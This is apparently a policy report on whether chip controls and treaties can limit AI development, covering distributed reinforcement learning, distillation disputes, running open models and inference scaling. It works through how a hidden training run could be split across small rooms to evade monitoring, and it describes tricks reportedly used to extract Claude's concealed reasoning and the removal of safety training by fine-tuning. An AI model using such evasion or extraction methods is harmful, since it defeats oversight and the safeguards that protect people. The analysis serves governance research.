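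Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning across the open internet in *INTELLECT-2*. Their company, Prime Intellect, started with QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights that had already been through reinforcement learning. Over two weeks, volunteers with varied hardware generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, while one trusted cluster did all the updating of the weights. In each round, the volunteers produced 16 attempts at each of 256 problems.

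Sending 62 gigabytes of weights to every volunteer took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second. In the main run, the volunteers returned enough checked attempts within 29 minutes of receiving the weights, and the cluster took about 21 minutes to learn from a batch. Because these stages overlapped, the cluster's chips were rarely idle. The volunteers supplied roughly four times as much compute as the cluster did.

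The model improved only a little. Its score on the 2024 mathematics contest rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and its score on a test of following instructions fell by two points. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the limited improvement to the starting model, where earlier reinforcement learning had already captured the easy gains. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the logistics work, but weak evidence that a scattered run can produce a much better model. Prime Intellect kept the asynchronous method for its next model, as *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes, but that doesn't mean the later run was scattered, because overlapping generation and updating also keeps chips busy inside a single data centre.

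Someone hiding a run of R1's size could split it across six rooms. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, updating the weights would take about 27,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours. One room of 16 H100s could do that in ten weeks while 72 chips in the other five rooms generated the attempts. V3 is a much bigger file than QwQ-32B and would take two and a half hours to send at the same speed. But DeepSeek's report describes a smaller experiment in which each batch of attempts was large enough for 16 updates. At that rate, the 8,000 or more updates that R1-Zero went through would need only about 500 deliveries, which would take 53 days in total and could overlap with the other work. With a low-rank add-on, the sender could leave out the frozen weights, and all 500 deliveries would take about ten hours.

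This calculation leaves out difficulties that a real run would face. Slow links mean that the model trains on attempts from older versions of itself. INTELLECT-2's main runs used attempts up to two rounds old, and Jaghouar and colleagues write that longer delays need further study. Cursor's engineers instead send new weights to the generating chips in the middle of an attempt, to keep the version making the attempts close to the version being trained. Cursor's tasks also need a separate copy of a software project for every attempt, so each site has much more to run than it would with a list of mathematics problems. Even so, a total of 88 chips in six rooms leaves a large margin for these difficulties.

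The largest runs can be spread across small sites in the same way, but they still need a great many chips. If xAI had done Grok 4's reinforcement learning in three months, it would have needed about 57,000 H100s. Four-fifths of those could in principle sit in 2,900 rooms, with 16 in each. Satellites and power meters would not detect the rooms, but a chip register should reveal a group of chips this large, which is one in every 275 H100-equivalents in the world.

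### When training looks like ordinary use

Inspectors who find the chips may still struggle to tell whether they are being used for training. In the scheme of Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. But a chip that generates attempts for reinforcement learning is running an existing model, which takes in a problem and puts out text just as it would for a customer. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, roughly 80% of the compute in a training run would look like ordinary use.

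Frequent weight changes would still be a clue that chips are doing reinforcement learning rather than serving customers. A company that serves customers usually keeps a model's weights unchanged for days or weeks, while the chips generating text in INTELLECT-2 received new weights in every round. If chips stored fingerprints of their weights, as Shavit proposed for pretraining, the fingerprints would reveal these changes. If training changed only a low-rank add-on, the large matrices would stay the same, so the fingerprints would have to cover the add-on too.

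Cursor already trains Composer on ordinary use. It uses customers' reactions as the reward signal and releases an improved version several times a day. The compute that answers a customer's question therefore also generates training data. A treaty that counted only the compute used to update the model would miss most of the compute in such a system. Counting the compute used to generate answers as well would mean treating ordinary use as training, and any popular product would soon exceed a cap of 10²³ FLOP.

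### The one-third rule in the European Union

The European Union has the nearest thing to a working rule on how much post-training makes a new model. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that most fine-tuning will fall below this line, and that the new provider has to document only its own changes. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

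The original developer can't trigger the rule, because anything it later does to its own model belongs to the same model's life cycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines. R1 and V3 would presumably count as one model for DeepSeek. An outsider who did the same work on V3 would have used about 5% of the original compute, too little to become a provider. Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 would exceed the threshold many times over, if the 85% figure is right and the Commission counts compute the same way.

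Outsiders often don't know how much compute the original training took. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier can't estimate the figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that the Act classes as a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for the rest. DeepSeek published the details of V3's training, so the threshold for modifying V3 is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If DeepSeek had kept them secret and the modifier had been unable to estimate the figure, the lower fallback would have applied, because V3 took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That threshold is about 33 times lower, and a project of R1's size would probably have crossed it.

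The Commission wrote the rule to decide who does the paperwork, and it makes sense for that purpose. As a safety limit, it would be loosest for the most powerful models, because outsiders could add more training to them without notice. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 50 times the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A treaty would need a fixed limit instead, and it would have to count successive modifications together. Otherwise, a series of developers could each stop just short of the limit and pass the weights on.

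## Distillation: training a model on another model's answers

Fine-tuning needs good examples, and a stronger model can write them. A developer who trains on those examples gets part of what the stronger model learned in reinforcement learning, without paying for that training. AI companies routinely use this method, called distillation, to make small versions of their own models that cost less to run. It has also caused a bitter dispute since early 2026, with American companies accusing Chinese ones of distilling American models without permission.

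### How the student learns

Distillation from text usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects questions, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with automatic tests.
2. The teacher answers each question, often several times, and writes out its reasoning along the way.
3. The developer throws away the answers that are wrong or unreadable.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student on the rest. At each token, training shifts the student's weights so that the token the teacher wrote becomes a little more likely.

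Another form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then picks one. The text shows only the pick. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%. A student that trains on text learns "Canberra". A student that trains on the probabilities also learns which mistake is tempting. With p for the teacher's probability and q for the student's, training on text minimises

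−log q(the token the teacher wrote)

while training on probabilities minimises

−Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

The teacher's output probabilities carry more information per token than its text does, but getting all of them requires the teacher's weights or a provider willing to share them. Outsiders who query a commercial model usually get only text.

Alibaba made Qwen3-8B, a small model, from its own much larger Qwen3-235B, to which it had full access. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the small model got its reasoning ability from the larger one, its teacher, without any reinforcement learning. Part of its training was "on-policy" distillation, in which the student writes the answers and is corrected token by token using the teacher's probabilities.

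### DeepSeek-R1's six students

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six students. It built them on open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta that had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. The training data were the same 800,000 or so examples, about 4.3 billion tokens in all, that DeepSeek had used to fine-tune R1, and each student went through them two or three times, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. For the student with 32 billion weights, the usual formula gives:

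6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × (2 to 3) ≈ 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is at most a quarter of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring starts in the MIRI draft. Sixteen H100s would finish the training in four to six days, and they have enough memory to train every weight. Even the 70-billion-weight student stays below the threshold, at 3.6–5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Preparing the teacher's examples also took little computation. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours, two to three times what training the 32-billion-weight student would take if the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed. The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 could supply that much in just over a second.

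Some projects use far fewer examples. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which cites a Reuters investigation. They used these to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. If the examples were as long as R1's and the researchers went through them three times, 16 H100s could do the training in less than five hours.

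According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that its students did better than the small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. Distillation was also the simpler method. The result is self-reported, but it counts against a claim by MindStudio, a software vendor, that training on finished text mostly copies a teacher's style and tone. However, the finished text that R1's students trained on included R1's reasoning.

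The students may not have R1's safeguards. R1 had a round of reinforcement learning for safety, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no record of similar training for the students.

### The dispute over American models

Most American companies don't publish their models' full reasoning. OpenAI keeps it encrypted, and Anthropic has its model Claude summarise it. Both companies restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

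In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google complained that Chinese companies were distilling their models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic made the most detailed charges. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much larger numbers and named more companies.

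| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days |

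These are counts of requests, and a request isn't always a training example. DeepSeek used some of the exchanges in the February count to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Much of the effort aimed to extract Claude's reasoning. Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Moonshot saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a statement of 30 September, describes a similar trick. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users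 on 24 and 25 July and attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI also said that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that it didn't know whether one actor was behind them all, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because the logs are private and the accusers compete with the accused. Anthropic has also long campaigned for chip export controls. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's version of the charges "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of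 the Chinese company SenseTime, who says the whole industry uses distillation and that the Americans want to "kick away the ladder". Some American companies also objected to the campaign against distillation. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that defended distillation as an essential technique and asked for narrow legal remedies against unlawful extraction (Caixin, *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026).

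### What governments have done

On 22 April 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of such campaigns, create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A day later the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In it, the White House promised to help American companies share information and detect extraction, and to look for ways to hold offenders to account, as Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports. In June, the president told agencies in a memorandum to form partnerships with companies to protect the companies' models.

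Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as standard practice and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times in November. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and "Entity List designations". The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not sell certain goods without a licence, so a listed developer could lose access to American chips. Chip controls would then serve as a punishment for distillation detected by other means.

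In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory against six Chinese companies. They recommended better detection, changes to how models respond to suspicious requests, and sharing intelligence between organisations, all of which are tasks for the companies that run the teacher models.

### How much of a strong model comes from its teacher

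The September advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. According to Caixin, the agencies also allege that DeepSeek trained R1 on data from American models and that its claim to have used little compute is therefore false. But DeepSeek's reported chip-hours could be accurate even if it did train on that data, because they would leave out the compute other companies used to train the teacher models. A treaty that counts only a developer's own FLOP would leave out that compute too.

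Kratsios made a more modest claim in April, writing that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times). Reuters likewise concluded from its investigation that distillation preserves selected skills and doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power. Sources in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also explain their progress. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If so, the case suggests that distillation saves time but that a large company can do without it.

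R1's students show that a few billion tokens of a teacher's answers can replace a good deal of reinforcement learning, at least for small students, but not pretraining. DeepSeek started each student from a model that another company had already pretrained. Pretraining a 32-billion-weight model on as many tokens as V3 would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute used for the distillation. For the largest models, companies seem to combine distillation with reinforcement learning, since the campaigns against Claude also collected tasks and grades for the companies' own reinforcement learning.

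Strong student models need large base models, but this would limit developers under a treaty less than it seems to. Good base models are already available for download, and a freeze on pretraining would leave developers free to distil into them.

### What a chip control would see

Chip inspectors could look for distillation at the teacher's data centre or at the student's. At the teacher's, distillation looks like ordinary use, because in both cases the chips are running the model to answer prompts. Anthropic concedes that a single prompt from a distillation campaign may look harmless. The pattern appears only across tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and only the company that provides the accounts can see it. Sometimes the requests are ordinary questions from real customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers'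 questions to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

Whether chip controls can limit the student's training depends on how much data the developer uses. Anthropic argues that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. The arithmetic partly supports this. A student with 32 billion active weights could train once on 9.7 million answers of R1's average length before reaching 10²² FLOP. A single pass over 151 million such answers, the count for Alibaba, would take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That exceeds the MIRI draft's cap on post-training and would take 16 H100s over a year. But a careful developer would first filter such a collection heavily. Anthropic itself found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, and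 using less data reduces the number of chips needed by the same proportion.

The remaining option is to check who may use the teacher. Anthropic looks for signs of networks of fake accounts, can require suspicious users to verify their identity, and bans those who fail. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic said early evidence showed its newer safeguards had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. The same article repeats a so far unverified claim from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because its defences were looser. Anthropic says Zhipu's researchers gave up on one well-guarded Claude model and moved to an older one and to another American company's model. Because distillers can switch models, account checks are only as effective as those of the least careful company with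 a good teacher.

Developers can avoid the checks by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with a model. Services that resell access to American models often save their users' conversations, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought such records for distillation. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* argues that the United States probably cannot stop the practice.

Account checks don't apply to an open-weight teacher. R1's weights fit in the memory of 16 H100s, and anyone who runs them gets the model's full reasoning and all its token probabilities. At DeepSeek's pace, those chips could generate the 800,000 examples in 13 days and train a 32-billion-weight student in another four to six. The MIRI draft would not require anyone to declare a cluster of that size.

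## Running a finished model

Controls on chips do almost nothing to stop someone from running a single copy of a finished model. Sixteen undeclared H100s can run DeepSeek-R1, but R1 dates from January 2025 and developers have released better open models since. A treaty also has to account for how many copies someone can run at once, and chip controls limit large numbers of copies fairly well. A developer barred from a big training run might still get the same results by using more compute on each answer, and it is much less certain how far chip controls can prevent this.

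### One copy of Mistral Large 4

On 29 October 2026, the French company Mistral put the weights of its largest model on the website Hugging Face, where anyone can download them (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model like V3, with about 1.05 trillion weights, of which it uses about 52 billion for any given token. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Lautier in *Mistral Large 4*, but says a compressed version needs only four B200 or B300 chips to run. Four B200s are about nine H100-equivalents, well below the MIRI draft's declaration line.

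Memory is the main obstacle to running a model this size. All the weights have to be in memory, because each token may need different experts. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, they take up 1.05 terabytes. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from a company that makes compressed models, recommends 1.2 terabytes to leave some working space. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so the 8-bit version just fits.

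Storing each weight less exactly makes the model smaller. Unsloth measured how often its compressed versions rank the same token as most likely as the original does:

| Precision | Memory needed | H100s with that much memory | Same top choice as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.2 TB | 15 | not given |
| 4-bit | 630 GB | 8 | 97.8% |
| 3-bit | 435–500 GB | 6–7 | 96–97% |
| 2-bit | 310–390 GB | 4–5 | 94–96% |
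| 1-bit | 256–270 GB | 4 | 91–92% |

These are a vendor's tests of its own product, and they don't show how well the compressed models do real work. If the smallest version differs from the original on one token in eleven, it will differ hundreds of times in a long answer. Many of those differences will be harmless synonyms, but a few could make a long proof or program fail. The 4-bit version looks like the safer choice for anyone with eight H100s.

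Some people won't need a data-centre chip to run a finished model. Hugging Face's team ran Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). The model must have been compressed further than the 4-bit version, which is too big for that machine. This is a problem for a treaty that measures clusters in H100-equivalents, because that unit counts arithmetic speed and ignores memory. The Apple computer has less than a tenth of an H100's arithmetic speed but enough memory to run the compressed model.

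### How fast sixteen chips would run it

As in reinforcement learning, chips generating text with a model spend much of their time fetching its weights from memory. A cluster that serves many users at once can use the same fetched weights for several of them, so it produces much more text per second in total than any one user receives.

Two rough estimates suggest that 16 H100s running Large 4 could produce about 2,700 or 7,600 tokens a second. The lower estimate is based on DeepSeek's preparation of R1's training examples, which yielded about 240 usable tokens a second from each chip. Large 4 has 1.4 times as many active weights, and the estimate assumes the same efficiency. The higher estimate assumes that each token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP and that the chips run at 5% of their rated speed.

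If each answer were as long as R1's average training example, the cluster could generate between 44,000 and 123,000 answers a day. The Apple computer could generate about 240, which is still plenty for one person with a dangerous question.

The Apple computer would be slow at longer jobs. In its comparison of coding agents, which use a model to carry out a task over many steps, Mistral counts tokens in millions per task. Writing a million tokens at 15 a second takes more than 18 hours. An agent's total also includes text that the model only reads, which is faster, but a home user would still wait a long time for work that would amount to a few minutes of the 16 H100s' combined output.

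Someone who runs a private copy can also change it. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking. Users of earlier open models removed such safeguards by fine-tuning, and there is no evidence that Large 4's would be much harder to remove.

How much this matters depends on how good open models are compared with the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In 2025 it had estimated that a model matching the frontier would fit on one high-end gaming card within a year. Those are averages over benchmarks, and the gap can be wider in practice. In a blind coding comparison that Mistral published, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral's Large 4 on 78% of prompts. Still, a treaty signed today would come too late to control models only a few months behind the frontier. People already have the files, and the hardware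 needed to run them falls below every declaration threshold that drafters have proposed.

### A million copies

Running many copies at once would take far more hardware. If one "copy" means one stream of work at 15 tokens a second, the Apple computer's speed, sixteen H100s could run between 180 and 510 copies of Large 4 at once. A million copies would take between 32,000 and 88,000 H100s, or roughly 0.2% to 0.6% of the world's H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

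A few hundred running copies of a model might be enough for a criminal hacking group or a small research laboratory, but not for a popular chatbot or for replacing much of a country's office work. So a chip treaty can reduce only the dangers that require running many copies. Once the weights have been leaked or released, the treaty comes too late to prevent harm that requires just one correct answer about a pathogen.

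Even a large fleet of chips would be hard to spot from outside, because copies of a model don't have to exchange data. A state could put 88,000 chips in 5,500 rooms of 16 without losing speed. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects monitoring of data centres, identity checks on cloud customers and chip export controls all to become less effective as more of the work moves to inference. His argument is reasonable for the first two, but the state would still have to get 88,000 chips, and a register of chips should show that many missing. A treaty could also cap the rate of inference at declared sites, or require checks on what they use it for, though neither would affect the hidden rooms.

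Evidence on how much of the world's AI compute goes to inference is patchy, and the two estimates here predate 2026. Amazon's old estimate that inference took 90% covered only its own machine-learning workload. Epoch AI estimated that inference took less than a third of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, because most went to research and experiments. The two figures are compatible, since a cloud company's customers mostly run models, while OpenAI also develops them.

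An appendix to Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates when a model's inference will have used more computation than its pretraining. For a model with 10¹² weights and 10¹³ training tokens, and assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, it puts this point at about 10 billion answers, when the model has written as many tokens as it was trained on. But each token takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as in inference, so the break-even point is nearer 30 billion answers. A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach that in a month.

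The longer each copy of a model thinks, the fewer copies the same chips can run. In Ord's example, developers use a hundred times as much inference per task, so the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first AI systems that match human workers might cost more than the workers do. Ord sees an advantage in this, since governments and safety researchers could study such systems before companies could afford to use them everywhere.

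### Can more thinking replace more training?

Inference scaling can also undermine limits on training compute. Ord made this argument in February 2025 and repeated it more cautiously in October. If extra inference improves a model's answers as much as extra training would, a developer can stay under a training limit and still reach the performance the limit was meant to prevent. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests:

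effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft would allow, could run with 10,000 times the usual inference, an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It would then gain the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute and perform like a model trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. In February, Ord wrote that this threatened to break the whole approach of training limits, but by October he wrote only that it "complicates" them.

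The simplest form of inference scaling shows both why the argument is plausible and where it might fail. The model tries a problem many times, and a separate check picks out a correct attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. More attempts help only if the model has some chance of solving the problem and something can recognise the right answer. A program can be run and a proof can be checked, but 500 business strategies or weapon designs are harder to test.

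The extra compute is used separately for each answer, so a user can save it for the few problems that justify it. On 16 H100s, using 10,000 times as much compute on every answer would cut Large 4's output to between 4 and 12 answers a day. That would be too few for a company with customers but enough for a government with one hard problem. Ord suggests that such a user might go up to 100,000 times as much compute, if the method keeps working at that scale.

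### What the measurements support

Published estimates of how much training compute extra inference can replace look fairly consistent, but most go back to a 2023 study for Epoch AI by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. They found that developers could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more for inference. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give a similar rate based on the 2023 study. They say most abilities stop improving after two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference, which save about two of training. In mathematics and programming, five to six extra orders save three to four.

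By those figures, Ord's example is too pessimistic for general ability. A model at the MIRI limit could imitate one trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP in general ability, and one trained with between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP in mathematics and programming.

The newest study is *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). It came out of a fellowship at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on training limits, though MIRI doesn't necessarily share its conclusions. The study matches public test results from the firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It groups models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used, then averages the ten best scores in each group. The four tests are graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME), a set of very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam),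 and reasoning over long documents.

On all four tests and in every release period, scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the best results still need both, and that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

The study's own numbers show a difference of 1.16 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, while 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25.

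| Estimate | Extra inference that replaces a factor of 10 in training |
|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10 to 100 times |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most abilities | 10 to 32 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and programming | 18 to 100 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times, in tokens |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14 times, in tokens |

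Token counts also don't directly measure compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. The standard way to get the most out of a training run is to increase the weights and the data in proportion, so a tenth of the training compute means about a third of the weights. If the smaller model handles fourteen times as many tokens, it needs only about 4.5 times as much compute.

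Real models often don't follow that recipe. The study also compares two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger took nine times as much compute to train but has only 1.4 times as many active weights. With that ratio, using 14 times as many tokens takes about 10 times as much compute. Either way, making up for a tenfold difference in training seems to take less compute than the stated 1.4 orders of magnitude suggest, which would make a limit on training less effective.

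The comparison is imprecise because each group of models spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so the real difference between two groups could be well above or below a factor of ten. Many of the training figures are estimates. The comparison also involves different models, and a newer model may both score higher and use more tokens for reasons unrelated to its thinking time.

The two OpenAI models offer a cleaner test, because OpenAI released them together and each can run at several levels of effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra thinking as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools to help customers, the smaller one gained more. In general, the larger model gained more from each extra token on the harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training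 most effectively on hard, long tasks, but the result seems to suggest the opposite, because a small model that gains less from extra thinking can't use it to catch up. If so, training limits would work best for the abilities that treaty drafters fear most. But this result comes from one pair of models, and each line on the graph is drawn through a handful of points.

The study also leaves out making repeated attempts and checking the results, the method for which Pistillo and Villalobos report the largest savings. It therefore can't rule out Ord's worry in mathematics and programming. The same may well be true of finding software flaws, because an attacker can test whether an attack works.

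*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a stronger claim than these measurements support. It argues that ability is no longer closely tied to training compute, and cites R1 as proof because it matched OpenAI's o1 with only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI never published o1's training compute. o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of inference from that of better training.

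The poster is more convincing on safety tests. A developer may test a model with a short thinking time and find it harmless, but a user may then let it think for far longer. The poster proposes that developers test at the longest thinking time they will offer and declare that limit. If the model's weights are published, though, the developer can declare a limit but can't enforce it, because whoever owns the chips decides how long the model thinks.

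### Costly answers and stolen weights

The trend toward using more compute for inference could also help a chip treaty. Ord points out that if good answers need a lot of inference, a thief who steals a model's weights still has to pay for the chips to run it. Open weights become less valuable for the same reason. If a model needs 100 times as much compute per answer, 16 H100s can run only two to five copies of it instead of a few hundred.

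In October, Ord added an important exception. Someone who wants only a few answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons, doesn't care much what each one costs. Inference scaling helps that person because it lets more of the models already available reach the necessary level of capability. So costly inference makes chip controls better at preventing mass use of stolen weights, but does little when a single answer is enough.

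High costs may not last either. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the price of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's main index has fallen about 73-fold a year, and cites a median of 50-fold from Epoch AI. (Leaving out one extreme group gives 27-fold.) At 73-fold a year, a hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in 13 months. But much of the fall comes from new models that do the same work with fewer weights or tokens. A thief with old weights doesn't benefit from those, and a treaty that stopped new training might slow the arrival of such models for everyone.

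### Using inference to make a better model

Ord's second argument is that a developer can use inference to produce training data. The developer lets a model think for a long time, keeps the good answers, and trains a new model to give them quickly. The developer then lets the new model think for a long time and trains the next one on its answers. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. If it works, a developer can repeatedly turn inference into lasting ability.

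It worked for the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started in 2017 with a network that knew nothing beyond the rules:

1. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program called on the network thousands of times to look ahead.
2. DeepMind trained the network to choose the searched moves directly, and to predict who would win.
3. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle began again.

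After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Its rating with search was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

Go has an exact score and perfectly clear rules, which most uses of a language model lack. Ord says the method could fail for language models by leveling off quickly, needing a larger model each round, or taking too many rounds. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no company succeed with it.

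Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for the method are in place. Inference is getting cheaper, and the number of active weights has shrunk by about 42% a year compared with what the standard training recipe recommends. But companies that serve millions of customers would want small, cheap models anyway, so the trend is weak evidence that anyone is running the loop.

For a rough calculation, suppose a hidden cluster runs rounds of post-training, each consisting of generating 800,000 answers from Large 4, as long as R1's examples, and training on them once. The answers take about 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the training about 1.3 × 10²¹. The MIRI cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training would allow 56 such rounds if inspectors counted both parts, or 75 if they counted only the training.

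Sixteen H100s lack the memory to change every weight, so they would use a low-rank add-on instead. Each round would take 10 to 22 days, which allows 17 to 37 rounds a year. If the model had to make 100 attempts at each answer, a single round would take two to five years.

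## Limits on chip sales: the United States export controls on China

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to hold back China's AI by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. No other government has limited AI hardware at this scale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and has revised them several times, as Nvidia designed chips to comply with them and Chinese companies found other ways to get computing power.

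Export controls are harder to enforce than a treaty because China never agreed to them. Nobody there has to declare a chip or admit an inspector, and the Chinese government has little reason to stop smugglers. The controls are also one-sided, since American companies may train models as large as they like. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the aim is to limit China's access to technology for modernising its military. The controls therefore test only one treaty provision, the limit on transfers, and under worse conditions than a treaty signed by China would face.

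### Chips designed to fit the rules

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 15,840.

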